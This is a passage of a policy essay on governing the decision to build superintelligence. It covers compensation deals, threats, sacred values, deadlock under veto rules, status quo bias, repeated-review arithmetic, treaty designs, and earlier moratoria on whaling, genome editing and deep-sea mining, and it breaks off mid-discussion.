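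Overconfidence can prevent a deal. Builders who are sure that a race would follow will pay no more than 20, while objectors who are more than 80% confident of a ban will ask for more than 20. Both would then reject conditional building, even though each side could gain from it whichever default turned out to be real.

### What the parties could offer each other

Money is only one of the things that builders could offer. Some other possible terms are:

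- **Shared benefits and access.** Builders could promise every country new medicines, computing power or a fixed share of the profits.
- **Security guarantees.** The leading state could promise not to use superintelligence to coerce others, and let their inspectors check.
- **Protected regions or ways of life.** Communities could keep human teachers, judges and workers, much as the US Supreme Court in 1972 let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade.
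- **Staged permission.** Developers could build slightly more capable systems one step at a time, and make a payment or concession at each step.
- **Division of space.** Groups with incompatible ideals could each take different parts of the universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of dividing up space. Most people might turn the Milky Way into a utopia that fits common-sense ethics, while a minority of total utilitarians fill the other reachable galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. A majority vote could easily prevent this outcome by banning something that only the minority valued.

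A small share of resources would also give some groups nearly everything they want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think these groups should get that share. They also suggest that people may be easier to satisfy before they become very rich, since rich people who already have what they most need may want more of everything else without limit.

These terms suit some objectors better than others. A state that fears coercion by a rival would value a security guarantee, and Nigeria might value guaranteed access to medicine. But distance would not satisfy someone who thinks creating digital minds is wrong anywhere. A deal also needs the agreement of everyone it is meant to satisfy, so a single bargain among 193 governments would bring back the problems of unanimity. A deal between the United States and China would be easier to reach, but Ord warns that moral trades can make things worse by the standards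 of people who took no part in them.

### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

Governments have already paid each other to give up harmful technology. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, many of them used in refrigerators. China and India at first stayed out because they expected to need many more refrigerators and thought that rich countries, which had caused most of the damage, should pay for the switch. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

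For HFCs, a later group of refrigerants that warm the climate, the Multilateral Fund (2025) will cover factories' lost profits, payments to displaced workers and the cost of patents. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that approves the money. By mid-2025 the committee had approved $4.28 billion for 10,198 projects. These had eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by harm to the ozone layer, slightly more than planned. The total approved has since reached $4.5 billion, with help for 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

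The Ozone Secretariat reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Fund was not responsible for all of this, since rich countries paid for their own changes and the Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. But the approach seems to be working for HFCs too. The Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

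The Fund also shows that who gets paid depends on what would happen without a deal. Developing countries could have kept making the chemicals, so the money went to countries that could do the damage rather than to those that would suffer most from it. A similar fund for superintelligence might pay the states and companies best able to build it, which many objectors would find hard to accept.

Donors' enthusiasm can also fade. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for its first three years and $965 million for 2024 to 2026. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. That is 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. If a halt on superintelligence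 depended on payments like these, a country that thought it had received too little could use the shortfall as a reason to leave.

The ozone case was also easier because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, so the Fund only had to cover the cost of switching. People who expect superintelligence to end disease don't see narrow AI as a close substitute, so they would want far more compensation for giving up superintelligence.

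### Risks that money can't cover

The example sets the objectors' cost at 30, which assumes that builders could compensate them for the danger. To some extent they could, since people accept small risks to their lives when they take dangerous jobs for higher wages. But the price rises steeply as the risk grows, because people can't use money after they die, and many wouldn't accept a 10% chance of dying for any sum. Builders would also have to pay in advance, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

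Builders also couldn't confine the risk to people who had accepted it. A government that wants to bury nuclear waste can look for a willing town, as Finland did at Eurajoki, but a country that refused payment for the risk of superintelligence would still bear it. Protected regions could shield a community's schools and courts from unwanted change, but they couldn't protect its members from extinction. Future generations couldn't accept payment. Bargaining is therefore much better suited to dividing the gains from superintelligence than to deciding how much risk of extinction to take.

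### Promises made before superintelligence

Most of the builders' gains would arrive after they had built superintelligence, so beforehand they could offer mostly promises. By the time those promises came due, the builders might be too powerful for anyone to enforce them. Suppose no deal means a ban, and the objectors think there is only a 25% chance that the builders will keep their word. Even a promise of the builders' entire gain of 100 units would be worth only 25 to the objectors, less than their loss of 30. The objectors would refuse the deal, even if the builders were honest and could have covered that loss with plenty left over.

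Ord suggests that people who don't trust each other could put money into escrow, where a third party holds it and whoever breaks the deal forfeits it. This works if a cheat would lose more than they would gain, which seems unlikely if they would gain control of the world economy. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible. That could help groups that bargain afterwards, but people deciding whether to permit superintelligence have to rely on the contracts they can make now.

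Builders could reduce the problem by giving others something before the launch, such as shares in the company, chips on their own territory or joint control over the system. Staged permission would also help, because objectors could refuse the next step if the builders broke a promise about the last one. But this protection would end with the step that made the builders too powerful to stop, and that step may be impossible to identify in advance.

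Paying a country not to build superintelligence raises a different problem of trust, because the payment achieves nothing if the country was never going to build it. Ord calls confidence that a deal changes someone's behaviour "counterfactual trust". He thinks contract law can't provide it, because even the person involved may not know what they would otherwise have done. A government could check whether a company had closed its data centres far more easily than it could check whether the company had been five or fifty years from superintelligence.

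### Threats

Because the default affects who gets paid, a party can gain by making the default worse for others. Suppose the builders in the example threaten a more reckless race, which would cost the objectors 90 instead of 50 and still be worth 80 to the builders. The Nash solution then gives x = −20. The objectors would pay the builders 20 to accept the same safety conditions, and the builders would not have to carry out the threat.

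Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish threats from ordinary trade. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. Even if only a few people carried out such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good that trade achieves, particularly on moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness. People with better values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people with worse values. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied the problem deeply and aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

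Offers of compensation can encourage bad behaviour even when nobody makes an explicit threat. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Similarly, a UN carbon-trading scheme gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and two Russian plants produced more of it once they could earn the credits. Ord doesn't expect such incentives to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that clearly backfired.

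The Multilateral Fund limits this problem with a cut-off date. For HFCs, it pays for converting factory capacity only if that capacity existed by the start of 2020, or 2024 in some countries. An agreement on superintelligence could similarly pay only for data centres built before negotiations began, so that building more would not bring more compensation. However, a government that already had a large programme could still threaten to use it.

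### Values that are not for sale

Some people would find an offer of payment insulting. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All of them opposed the compromises in question, and some were moral absolutists, who rejected any trade-off over the issue however much their people stood to gain. Among the settlers, 46% said it was never permissible to give up part of the land of Israel.

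The researchers randomly showed each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version for one group of settlers required Israel to give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

Participants who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it included money or another material benefit. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition when the deal included such a benefit or the promise of a life free from war. But they became less hostile when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Among the Palestinian students, such concessions roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

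These were survey answers about hypothetical deals in one long and violent conflict, so they only suggest how people might respond to deals over superintelligence. But some opponents probably do regard human self-government, or the creation of minds, as something nobody may sell. Offering them a share of the profits could make them more determined to resist. The same offer might win over people who object mainly because they expect to lose their jobs, so negotiators would need to know why people objected.

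Governments can come to see a technology as sacred too. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, as saying that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which originally had no religious significance. A country that came to see building its own AI as a matter of national dignity might also resent being offered money to stop.

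*Reframing Sacred Values*, by Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod, explores how negotiators can sometimes get around sacred values by describing an issue differently. AI companies could, for instance, publicly acknowledge that they had no right to endanger people without their consent, and describe payments as a duty rather than a price. That might make some objectors more willing to talk, but they might still not trust the deal. The symbolic concessions that Ginges and colleagues tested reduced participants' anger but did not make them more confident that the agreement would work.

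## What happens when nothing is decided

If a bargain falls through and no vote settles the matter, the default continues. No country enforces a ban on superintelligence today, so developers can keep trying to build it while governments argue. If governments fail to agree on an AI framework within the year that Guterres gave them, no company will have to stop. If a ban were already enforced, the same failure would leave it in place. Deadlock therefore helps developers now but would help their opponents under a ban, whichever side has the better case.

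If deliberation deadlocks under a ban, people can keep arguing for as long as the ban holds. Without a ban, they can argue only until somebody builds a superintelligence, and by then it may be too late to choose anything else.

### Questions that nobody raises

A question may never reach a vote because leaders have limited a community's decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating its values, myths, institutions and procedures, sometimes without realising it. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this nondecision-making in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. It would keep a ban on superintelligence from ever becoming an issue, whereas a parliament that debates a ban and rejects it has made a decision.

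One of their examples is Springdale, an American town whose school administrators had serious grievances. The town had strongly rural values, few professionals among its leaders and a tradition of deciding everything by unanimous vote. The administrators saw that they would lose and kept quiet, so nobody had to vote against them. A ban that only a consensus could lift might also keep a scientist quiet who came to believe that superintelligence was safe. Saying so could damage the scientist's career and would probably change nothing.

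In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with the general bias of a community's habits and rules, and that studying ordinary decisions could serve the same purpose. Covert control and general bias need different remedies. If companies secretly lobby to keep a ban off the agenda, journalists can expose them. If a ban stays off the agenda because no institution has the job of raising it, governments have to give some body that job. The choice among the four options is largely in this second situation today.

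### Veto players and the default

Once a question is on the agenda, the default affects what people can agree on. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group that has to agree before a policy can change. He calls the set of outcomes that could replace the status quo its winset. If there are many veto players, they want very different things and each is internally united, the winset is small and large changes are impossible.

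Suppose three governments each have a veto and would ideally halt development for 5, 20 and 60 years. Between any two options, each prefers whichever is closer in length to its ideal. If there is no ban, the government that wants 5 years will accept only halts shorter than 10 years, since a 10-year halt is as far from its ideal as no halt at all. The other two would also prefer any such halt to none, so all three could agree on anything under 10 years. If a 100-year ban is already in force, the government that wants 60 years will accept only halts longer than 20 years, and the three could agree on anything between 20 and 100.

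The governments want the same things in both cases, but the two ranges don't overlap. A government that can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer has an advantage, but only within the range. Starting from no ban, even the most cautious government could get no more than 10 years. A fourth veto player that wanted no halt would prevent any agreement if there was no ban, but would change nothing if the 100-year ban was in force. One that wanted the full 100 years would have the opposite effect.

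Tsebelis finds the same pattern in public finance. Having many veto players keeps deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland. So deadlock most benefits whoever set the default before deliberation began. A temporary ban "while humanity decides" gives a large advantage to people who never want superintelligence, and letting development continue in the meantime gives at least as large an advantage to people who want it soon.

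### Whether a reflection could last for ever

Hanson objects to what would happen in a long reflection once waiting became the default. He argues that many small changes add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take global coordination strong enough to count as world government. People living under it would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the regime might continue forever.

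A year earlier, Stocker (2020) had asked in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, "why would we ever want to stop?" if humanity really could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project. He suspects that hardly anyone would want the reflection to end, whereas Hanson fears that a minority would prevent it from ending.

Hanson's argument is weaker against Ord's current version, in which only radical steps have to wait. Society would keep changing, and a ban on superintelligence needs less enforcement than a ban on all irreversible change. But people could still get used to living without superintelligence, and a small group could keep the ban in place if lifting it required consensus.

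Reflection doesn't require such rules, however. If 60% of voters could end it, a small group could not hold everyone else back. This answers Hanson's objection but not Stocker's, because no threshold helps if most people always vote to continue. Still, a majority that always votes for delay is getting what it wants, so anyone who objects has to show that these voters are mistaken, for example because they prefer whatever they are used to.

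Defenders can also accept that the delay might never end and argue that it would still be better than catastrophe, since a civilisation without superintelligence could go on curing diseases and reducing poverty. The strength of this reply depends on how likely catastrophe would otherwise be. It is also awkward for Ord, because he defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a reflection that nobody could ever end might meet that definition.

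Bentham's Bulldog suggests in *For A Deep Reflection* that the reflection needn't take long, because AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make in 1,000 on their own. A shorter reflection would leave less time for new habits to form. But like Yudkowsky's proposal, this one relies partly on help from superintelligence. A reader of the essay commented that the risk of everyone dying during the reflection should limit its length.

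### Status quo bias

Experiments suggest that people favour an option because it is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of hypothetical choices. In one, the student had inherited money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students saw all four as new options. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of them, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students were more likely to choose an option if it was the status quo.

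To show the size of the effect, Samuelson and Zeckhauser applied their results to an imaginary election. An incumbent who would otherwise tie with a single challenger would win 59% to 41%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and the others 20.5% each. An incumbent whom only 9% would choose in a neutral contest could still come first, with 25.4%. If the same figures held for the four options on superintelligence, a ban or an unregulated race could win because it was already in force, even if few people would choose it from scratch.

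Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered the election as a metaphor, not a forecast. The bias was also weaker when people had strong preferences, as many people do about superintelligence. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected it to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with the status quo and may not notice that they have a choice. They described a German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered dozens of designs for the new site, and the townspeople chose one very like the old town's winding layout, which had grown up over centuries.

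The basic finding has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios with two American samples of just over 300 people each. They found the bias in every scenario except a choice of car colour. They also discuss evidence that people tend to assume, often without thinking, that existing things are good, especially if they have existed for a long time. This gives some support to Hanson's prediction that people would grow attached to a long reflection, though none of these experiments lasted for generations.

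### The reversal test in both directions

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to tell when preferring the status quo is probably a mistake. It works for anything that varies by degrees, and their example was human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent. If they also think it would be bad to make everyone less intelligent, they should explain why the present level is the best. If they have no good explanation, they may have status quo bias.

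Someone who opposes slowing AI down today should say whether it would be better to speed it up. If they reject both, they need a reason to think that commercial competition and the supply of chips have produced the right pace. Likewise, under a ban, someone who opposes raising the limit on training runs should say whether they would lower it.

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to keep the status quo. The disruption of changing may outweigh the benefits, which could justify the United States in keeping miles and pounds. Or the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. Supporters of a ban would probably give the second reason, since slightly larger training runs might produce something nobody can control. But that risk is also a reason to lower the limit, so it doesn't explain why the current limit is right. They would have to add that a lower limit would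 do too much damage to medicine or other useful work.

Bostrom and Ord's second test is for people who say that change itself is the problem. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, and a supporter of the current limit wants to lower it to a third of its level to keep the danger the same. If the method later turns out not to work and the supporter would still leave the lower limit in place, they have good reason to think the lower limit would have been better all along. Now suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories, and someone who is happy with today's pace wants governments to pay for new ones. If they would keep the extra factories running after the old ones reopened, they should probably have wanted faster progress in the first place.

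The tests work less well for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. It would be a strange coincidence if a limit on computing was exactly right, but one can reasonably think that both the present world and a slightly more cautious one are better than a world with superintelligence. This makes the tests more useful for something like OpenAI's proposed series of limits than for the choice between building superintelligence and never building it. Bostrom and Ord devised the tests but haven't settled that choice with them. Ord would wait thousands of years, while the best delay in Bostrom's models is usually less than ten years.

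### The arithmetic of repeated review

Suppose the world reviews a ban every ten years, and each review has an independent 10% chance of lifting it. The probability that the ban lasts through n reviews is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 for ten reviews and 0.01 for 44. On average the ban would last a century, much shorter than Ord would like.

A ban with regular reviews may therefore be far from permanent, even if each review is very likely to keep it. Supporters of superintelligence have to win only one review, because nobody can hold another after a superintelligence has taken control. The frequency of reviews can matter as much as the voting rule. If reviews took place every year, each with the same 10% chance of lifting the ban, the ban would have only a 35% chance of lasting a decade.

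Requiring two successful reviews in a row would greatly reduce this advantage. The chance that the ban lasted through ten reviews would rise from 35% to 92%, and the average wait would rise from 100 years to 1,100.

The result also changes if people grow used to the ban and become less likely to lift it. In the table, the first review always has a 10% chance of lifting the ban.

| Chance of lifting the ban at later reviews | Lasts through 10 reviews | Lasts through 44 reviews | Never lifted |
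|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 10% | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| falls by a tenth each time | 51% | 36% | 36% |
| falls by half each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A ban under repeated review is certain to end eventually only if the chances of lifting it at each future review add up to infinity. A constant 10% chance meets this condition. If the chance starts at 10% and halves at each review, the chances add up to only 20%, so the ban will probably last for ever unless one of the first few reviews lifts it. The chance could also rise, for example if safety research made steady progress.

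The assumption of independence is also questionable, because the same governments would often block the same proposal for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some government with a veto will never agree to lift the ban, and that otherwise each review has a 20% chance of lifting it. The first review still has a 10% chance of success, but the ban now has a 50% chance of lasting forever, however many reviews are held. Hanson's worry about a small group is therefore much more serious than it would seem from the 10% chance alone.

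### How a ban can end without a verdict

These calculations assume that a ban lasts until a review lifts it, but it could also collapse. A country might leave openly, build in secret or never join. Training a dangerous system could also come to need so little computation that the ban no longer covered it. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a given system. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. After eight to nine years, it would take fewer than 10²², which the draft would allow without monitoring.

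Even under the draft's limits on research, a single discovery could do a lot of damage. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Methods other than today's deep learning might need far less. If the computation needed kept falling, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

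Suspicion could end a ban even if everyone was obeying it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false report of a hidden data centre could be enough to start a race. The race might be short, because the draft agreement would leave existing chips in monitored use. If governments destroyed those chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country that broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of what today's AI can do for them.

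Even a small yearly risk of collapse matters over the periods Ord has in mind. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century without collapsing and almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years. If such bans were also reviewed every ten years, with a 10% chance of being lifted each time, about half would end by collapse and half by a verdict. If the chance of being lifted started at 10% and halved at each later review, more than four in five would end by collapse.

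A ban that is too hard to lift legally may therefore leave the decision on whether to build superintelligence to the first government or company willing to break the rules, perhaps long after a careful project could have gone ahead. Tsebelis expects something similar within countries. If a presidential system can't solve its problems because nobody can change the status quo, a military regime may replace it.

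Officials may also gain power when politicians are deadlocked. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to become more active and independent, since legislators can't easily overrule them. Under a ban, inspectors might have to decide whether a new training method broke rules that negotiators wrote before it existed. If governments couldn't agree to overrule the inspectors, their technical rulings could slowly tighten the ban or make it ineffective.

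### Designs that force a decision

A treaty could reduce the danger of deadlock by specifying in advance what happens if governments can't agree.

| Design | What happens if people can't agree | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | the ban ends on a fixed date | builders |
| Scheduled vote to lift the ban | the ban continues | opponents |
| Falling threshold | the ban continues until support is high enough | opponents at first, then builders |
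| Named judge | the judge rules on whether the conditions hold | whoever expects the judge to agree with them |

A sunset clause ends a ban unless governments renew it, so doing nothing changes the policy. This illustrates Tsebelis's point that the default isn't always the status quo. If 45% of votes are for continuing the ban, 45% are for ending it and 10% are abstentions, neither side has a majority of all votes. A ban with a sunset clause would then end, while one that needed a majority to lift it would continue. A sunset clause prevents an accidental permanent ban, but it could permit superintelligence by accident, which is much worse if the system turns out to be uncontrollable.

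A scheduled vote prevents nondecision, because the question comes up whether or not anyone dares to raise it. It also produces a result if voters face only two options and a simple majority decides. With a higher threshold, it may only confirm that people are deadlocked.

With a falling threshold, the share of votes needed to lift the ban could start at 90% and drop by five percentage points at each review until it reached 60%. If support stayed at 66%, the ban would end at the sixth review. Opponents would know they were losing their power to block, so they would have good reason to bargain early for strict safety conditions. But builders could wait instead of compromising, and they might have less reason to persuade anyone.

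A named judge, such as a panel of scientists, could decide whether the conditions for lifting a ban have been met, so 193 governments would not have to agree. A deadline and a duty to publish reasons would make it harder for the panel to avoid ruling. But its members might still be too cautious, because everyone would blame them if they approved a superintelligence that killed people, and few would blame them for cures that went undiscovered under the ban. Governments would also have to agree on who sat on the panel, and each would want members likely to share its view.

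Some designs limit vetoes without abolishing them. Tsebelis describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman for a parliament with a senate that can't veto everything, and for referendums that one government calls and a later one holds. Under a treaty on superintelligence, one review conference could write the question and the next could put it to a vote. The delegates who wrote the question would then find it harder to predict who would benefit from its wording.

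A treaty could also set different defaults for different levels of capability. Limits on moderately capable systems could expire unless governments renewed them, while the ban on superintelligence stayed in force until governments voted to lift it. Each side would then have something to lose by refusing to decide, because opponents of building would lose the lower limits and builders would still be barred from superintelligence.

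## What happened to earlier moratoria that waited for agreement

Governments and scientists have already tried several of these designs on other technologies. The table compares five pauses and one ban whose creators expected them to be revisited, and one set of talks that has never produced a pause.

| Case | How the pause began | Exit rule | Who judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling | vote of the International Whaling Commission, 1982 | review by 1990, and a three-quarters vote to change it | member governments, with scientific advice | still in force in 2026, though Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted outside it |
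| Heritable human genome editing | statement by a scientific summit, 2015 | proof of safety and "broad societal consensus" | nobody | a Chinese scientist ignored it in 2018, and it has no agreed end |
| Deep-sea mining | no mining until an international authority adopts rules | consensus on the rules, with a two-year deadline that a state can trigger | the authority's council of 36 states | the council missed the deadline, and a company turned to the United States |
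| Autonomous weapons | no pause yet | consensus needed even to start one | 128 states | talks continue until 2028 |
| Recombinant DNA | letter from leading biologists, 1974 | a conference on the hazards | the scientists, then a US funding agency | ended in 1975 with safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research | US government stopped funding it, 2014 | a new policy for reviewing projects | the US government | ended in 2017, but a new pause began in 2025 |
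| Antarctic mining | treaty, 1991 | detailed voting rules, which loosen in 2048 | the treaty's members | still in force |

### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission adopted its moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, according to WWF (2007). Abstentions don't count towards the three-quarters threshold, so the moratorium passed with one vote to spare. Governments that want to lift it need the same majority.

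The whaling moratorium set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". By 1990, the commission was to assess its effects on whales and "consider modification". Members could meet that obligation by considering a change and rejecting it, and if they did nothing, the limits stayed at zero.

Many supporters described the whaling moratorium as temporary. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, quotes Britain's delegation as saying in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain's as calling it a temporary interruption. Morishita later chaired the International Whaling Commission and argues for whaling, but these quotations come from the commission's meetings. Even then, Britain wanted healthy whale stocks and also satisfactory methods of killing, which the moratorium's text doesn't require. The commission's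 *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the 1982 vote, only the first of which research could remove: scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers for members to agree on catch limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

The commission's Scientific Committee removed it, or came close. It spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches. *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, published in The Independent at the time, explained that nobody could hunt a population that had fallen below 54% of its natural size, and that quotas would let populations grow to more than 70%. The method also allowed for false catch reports and environmental disasters. One fisheries expert on the committee thought that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if held to the same standard. Some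 minke whale populations could still meet it.

The committee backed the method unanimously, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned. He wrote that the reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point of a scientific committee was if members treated its unanimous advice with contempt.

The International Whaling Commission accepted the method a year later, but its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred anyone from using it until members had also agreed on inspection, surveys, and ways to keep total catches within the limits, and had written all of this into the commission's binding rules. The commission had good reason to want inspectors, since it had just learned that the Soviet Union had concealed large catches, including blue whales. Morishita accepts that catch limits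 need enforcement but believes opponents of whaling used the negotiations to stall.

The negotiations lasted until 2006 and, by Morishita's count, took more than 40 meetings. Delegates discussed observers on ships, satellite tracking, DNA registers of dead whales, animal welfare and who would pay. In 2004 the chair proposed a compromise that would have confined whaling to national waters for an initial period, perhaps five years, but it didn't win enough support. The next year Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It received 23 of the 52 votes cast and needed 39. Members then voted 25 to 3, with 28 abstentions, to continue talking, and a year later the working group declared an impasse.

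Each side blamed the other. Opponents of whaling said that the whaling countries had refused international observers and the cost of enforcement. Morishita says that whenever those countries accepted one condition, their opponents proposed another. The commission's account supports neither version fully, but it records that members disagreed about whether completing the scheme should lead to lifting the moratorium. Some of the governments negotiating the conditions might therefore have refused to lift it even if every condition had been met.

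The three-quarters rule is only part of the explanation. In 2006 a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was "no longer necessary" passed by a single vote, though some opponents called it invalid because they didn't recognise Iceland's membership. In 2018 a declaration reaffirming the moratorium passed by 40 votes to 27, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. If a simple majority had been enough, members might have lifted the moratorium in 2006 and restored it later. But Japan's plan to resume some whaling lost by 27 votes to 41 at the 2018 meeting, so it would have failed under a simple majority too (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018*). The plan would also have let a simple majority change catch limits in future, but adopting that rule required three quarters of the vote.

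In 2010 the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year compromise, which also failed. The moratorium would formally remain, the commission would tolerate some whaling, and the whaling countries would kill substantially fewer whales. Campaigners and the Australian press attacked the proposal as the end of the moratorium. Morishita argues that most governments lose nothing at home by opposing whaling, whereas a compromise would have been politically risky. By his account, they cared more about keeping the moratorium as a symbol than about saving whales.

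Countries that opposed the whaling moratorium had ways to avoid it from the start. Under the whaling convention, a state that formally objects to a new rule isn't bound by it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected. Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted under an exemption for scientific research. In 1993 Norway allowed its whalers to take 296 minke whales, 160 of them for commerce. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium.

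Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave too. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though it was obliged to do so by 1990. Japan promised to stop whaling in the Antarctic and hunt only in its own waters. It also promised to calculate its catches by the method scientists had developed for the commission, and it began using that method after it left.

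Both sides have also had reason to recruit new members, since any government can join by notifying the United States. The Japan Times (2018) reported that 41 members supported whaling and 48 opposed it, with allegations of vote-buying on both sides. If all 89 had voted, lifting the moratorium would have taken 67 votes. A treaty on superintelligence would need rules on who can join and vote, or opponents of a ban could try to lift it by recruiting friendly states.

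The latest attempt to revive commercial whaling ended in October 2026, when a proposal by Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries was withdrawn on the last day of a meeting in Hobart (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic also failed, as it had at several earlier meetings. Neither side can get the three-quarters majority needed to change the rules.

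### Heritable human genome editing

Scientists who wanted to hold back heritable genome editing, which alters embryos, eggs or sperm so that the changes pass to later generations, had no equivalent of the whaling commission's members, votes and threshold. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington, and its organisers declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

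This case comes closest to the two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The organisers didn't say which society had to agree, how much agreement counted as broad, or who would measure it, though they did ask for regular reviews.

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which had co-hosted the summit, concluded that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious inherited diseases under strict oversight. It called for continuing public participation instead of the consensus required by the second condition. Participation is much easier to achieve, because a government can consult the public without getting people to agree. Critics thought the experts had dropped a promise they had made to everyone else. A defender could say the committee had recognised that no country would ever meet the original condition.

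In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. He had worked largely in secret, and his work met neither the summit's criteria nor the 2017 committee's, so the change in wording can't have authorised it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

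Eighteen scientists and ethicists responded in 2019 by proposing a better rule for ending a moratorium. They included Paul Berg, who had led the pause on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Under their plan, countries would ban clinical use of embryo editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit it after giving public notice, consulting other countries, and finding broad consensus within its own society. The plan therefore requires national consensus rather than an impossible global one. It would work much less well for superintelligence, which could affect every country wherever it was built, whereas a French decision to edit French embryos has little effect on Kenya.

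Governments never adopted the plan. A third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and said the necessary safety standards and governance were missing. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. The same year, American start-ups announced that they wanted to develop the technology. Since 2015, Congress has attached a clause to annual spending laws that stops US regulators from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. The restriction expires unless Congress renews it, which it now does routinely.

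The pause on heritable genome editing has largely held for more than a decade without a treaty, with three known births of edited children. One reason is that few people lose much by waiting, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening their embryos.

### Deep-sea mining

The law on deep-sea mining includes a way to force a decision, which the genome-editing summit lacked. The International Seabed Authority, created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, controls mining beyond national waters. It has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has never finished the rules for commercial mining, which its council must adopt by consensus.

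A 1994 agreement included a procedure for deadlock. If a state whose company wants to mine makes a formal request, the council has two years to complete the rules. If the council misses that deadline and the company applies anyway, the council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made such a request in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

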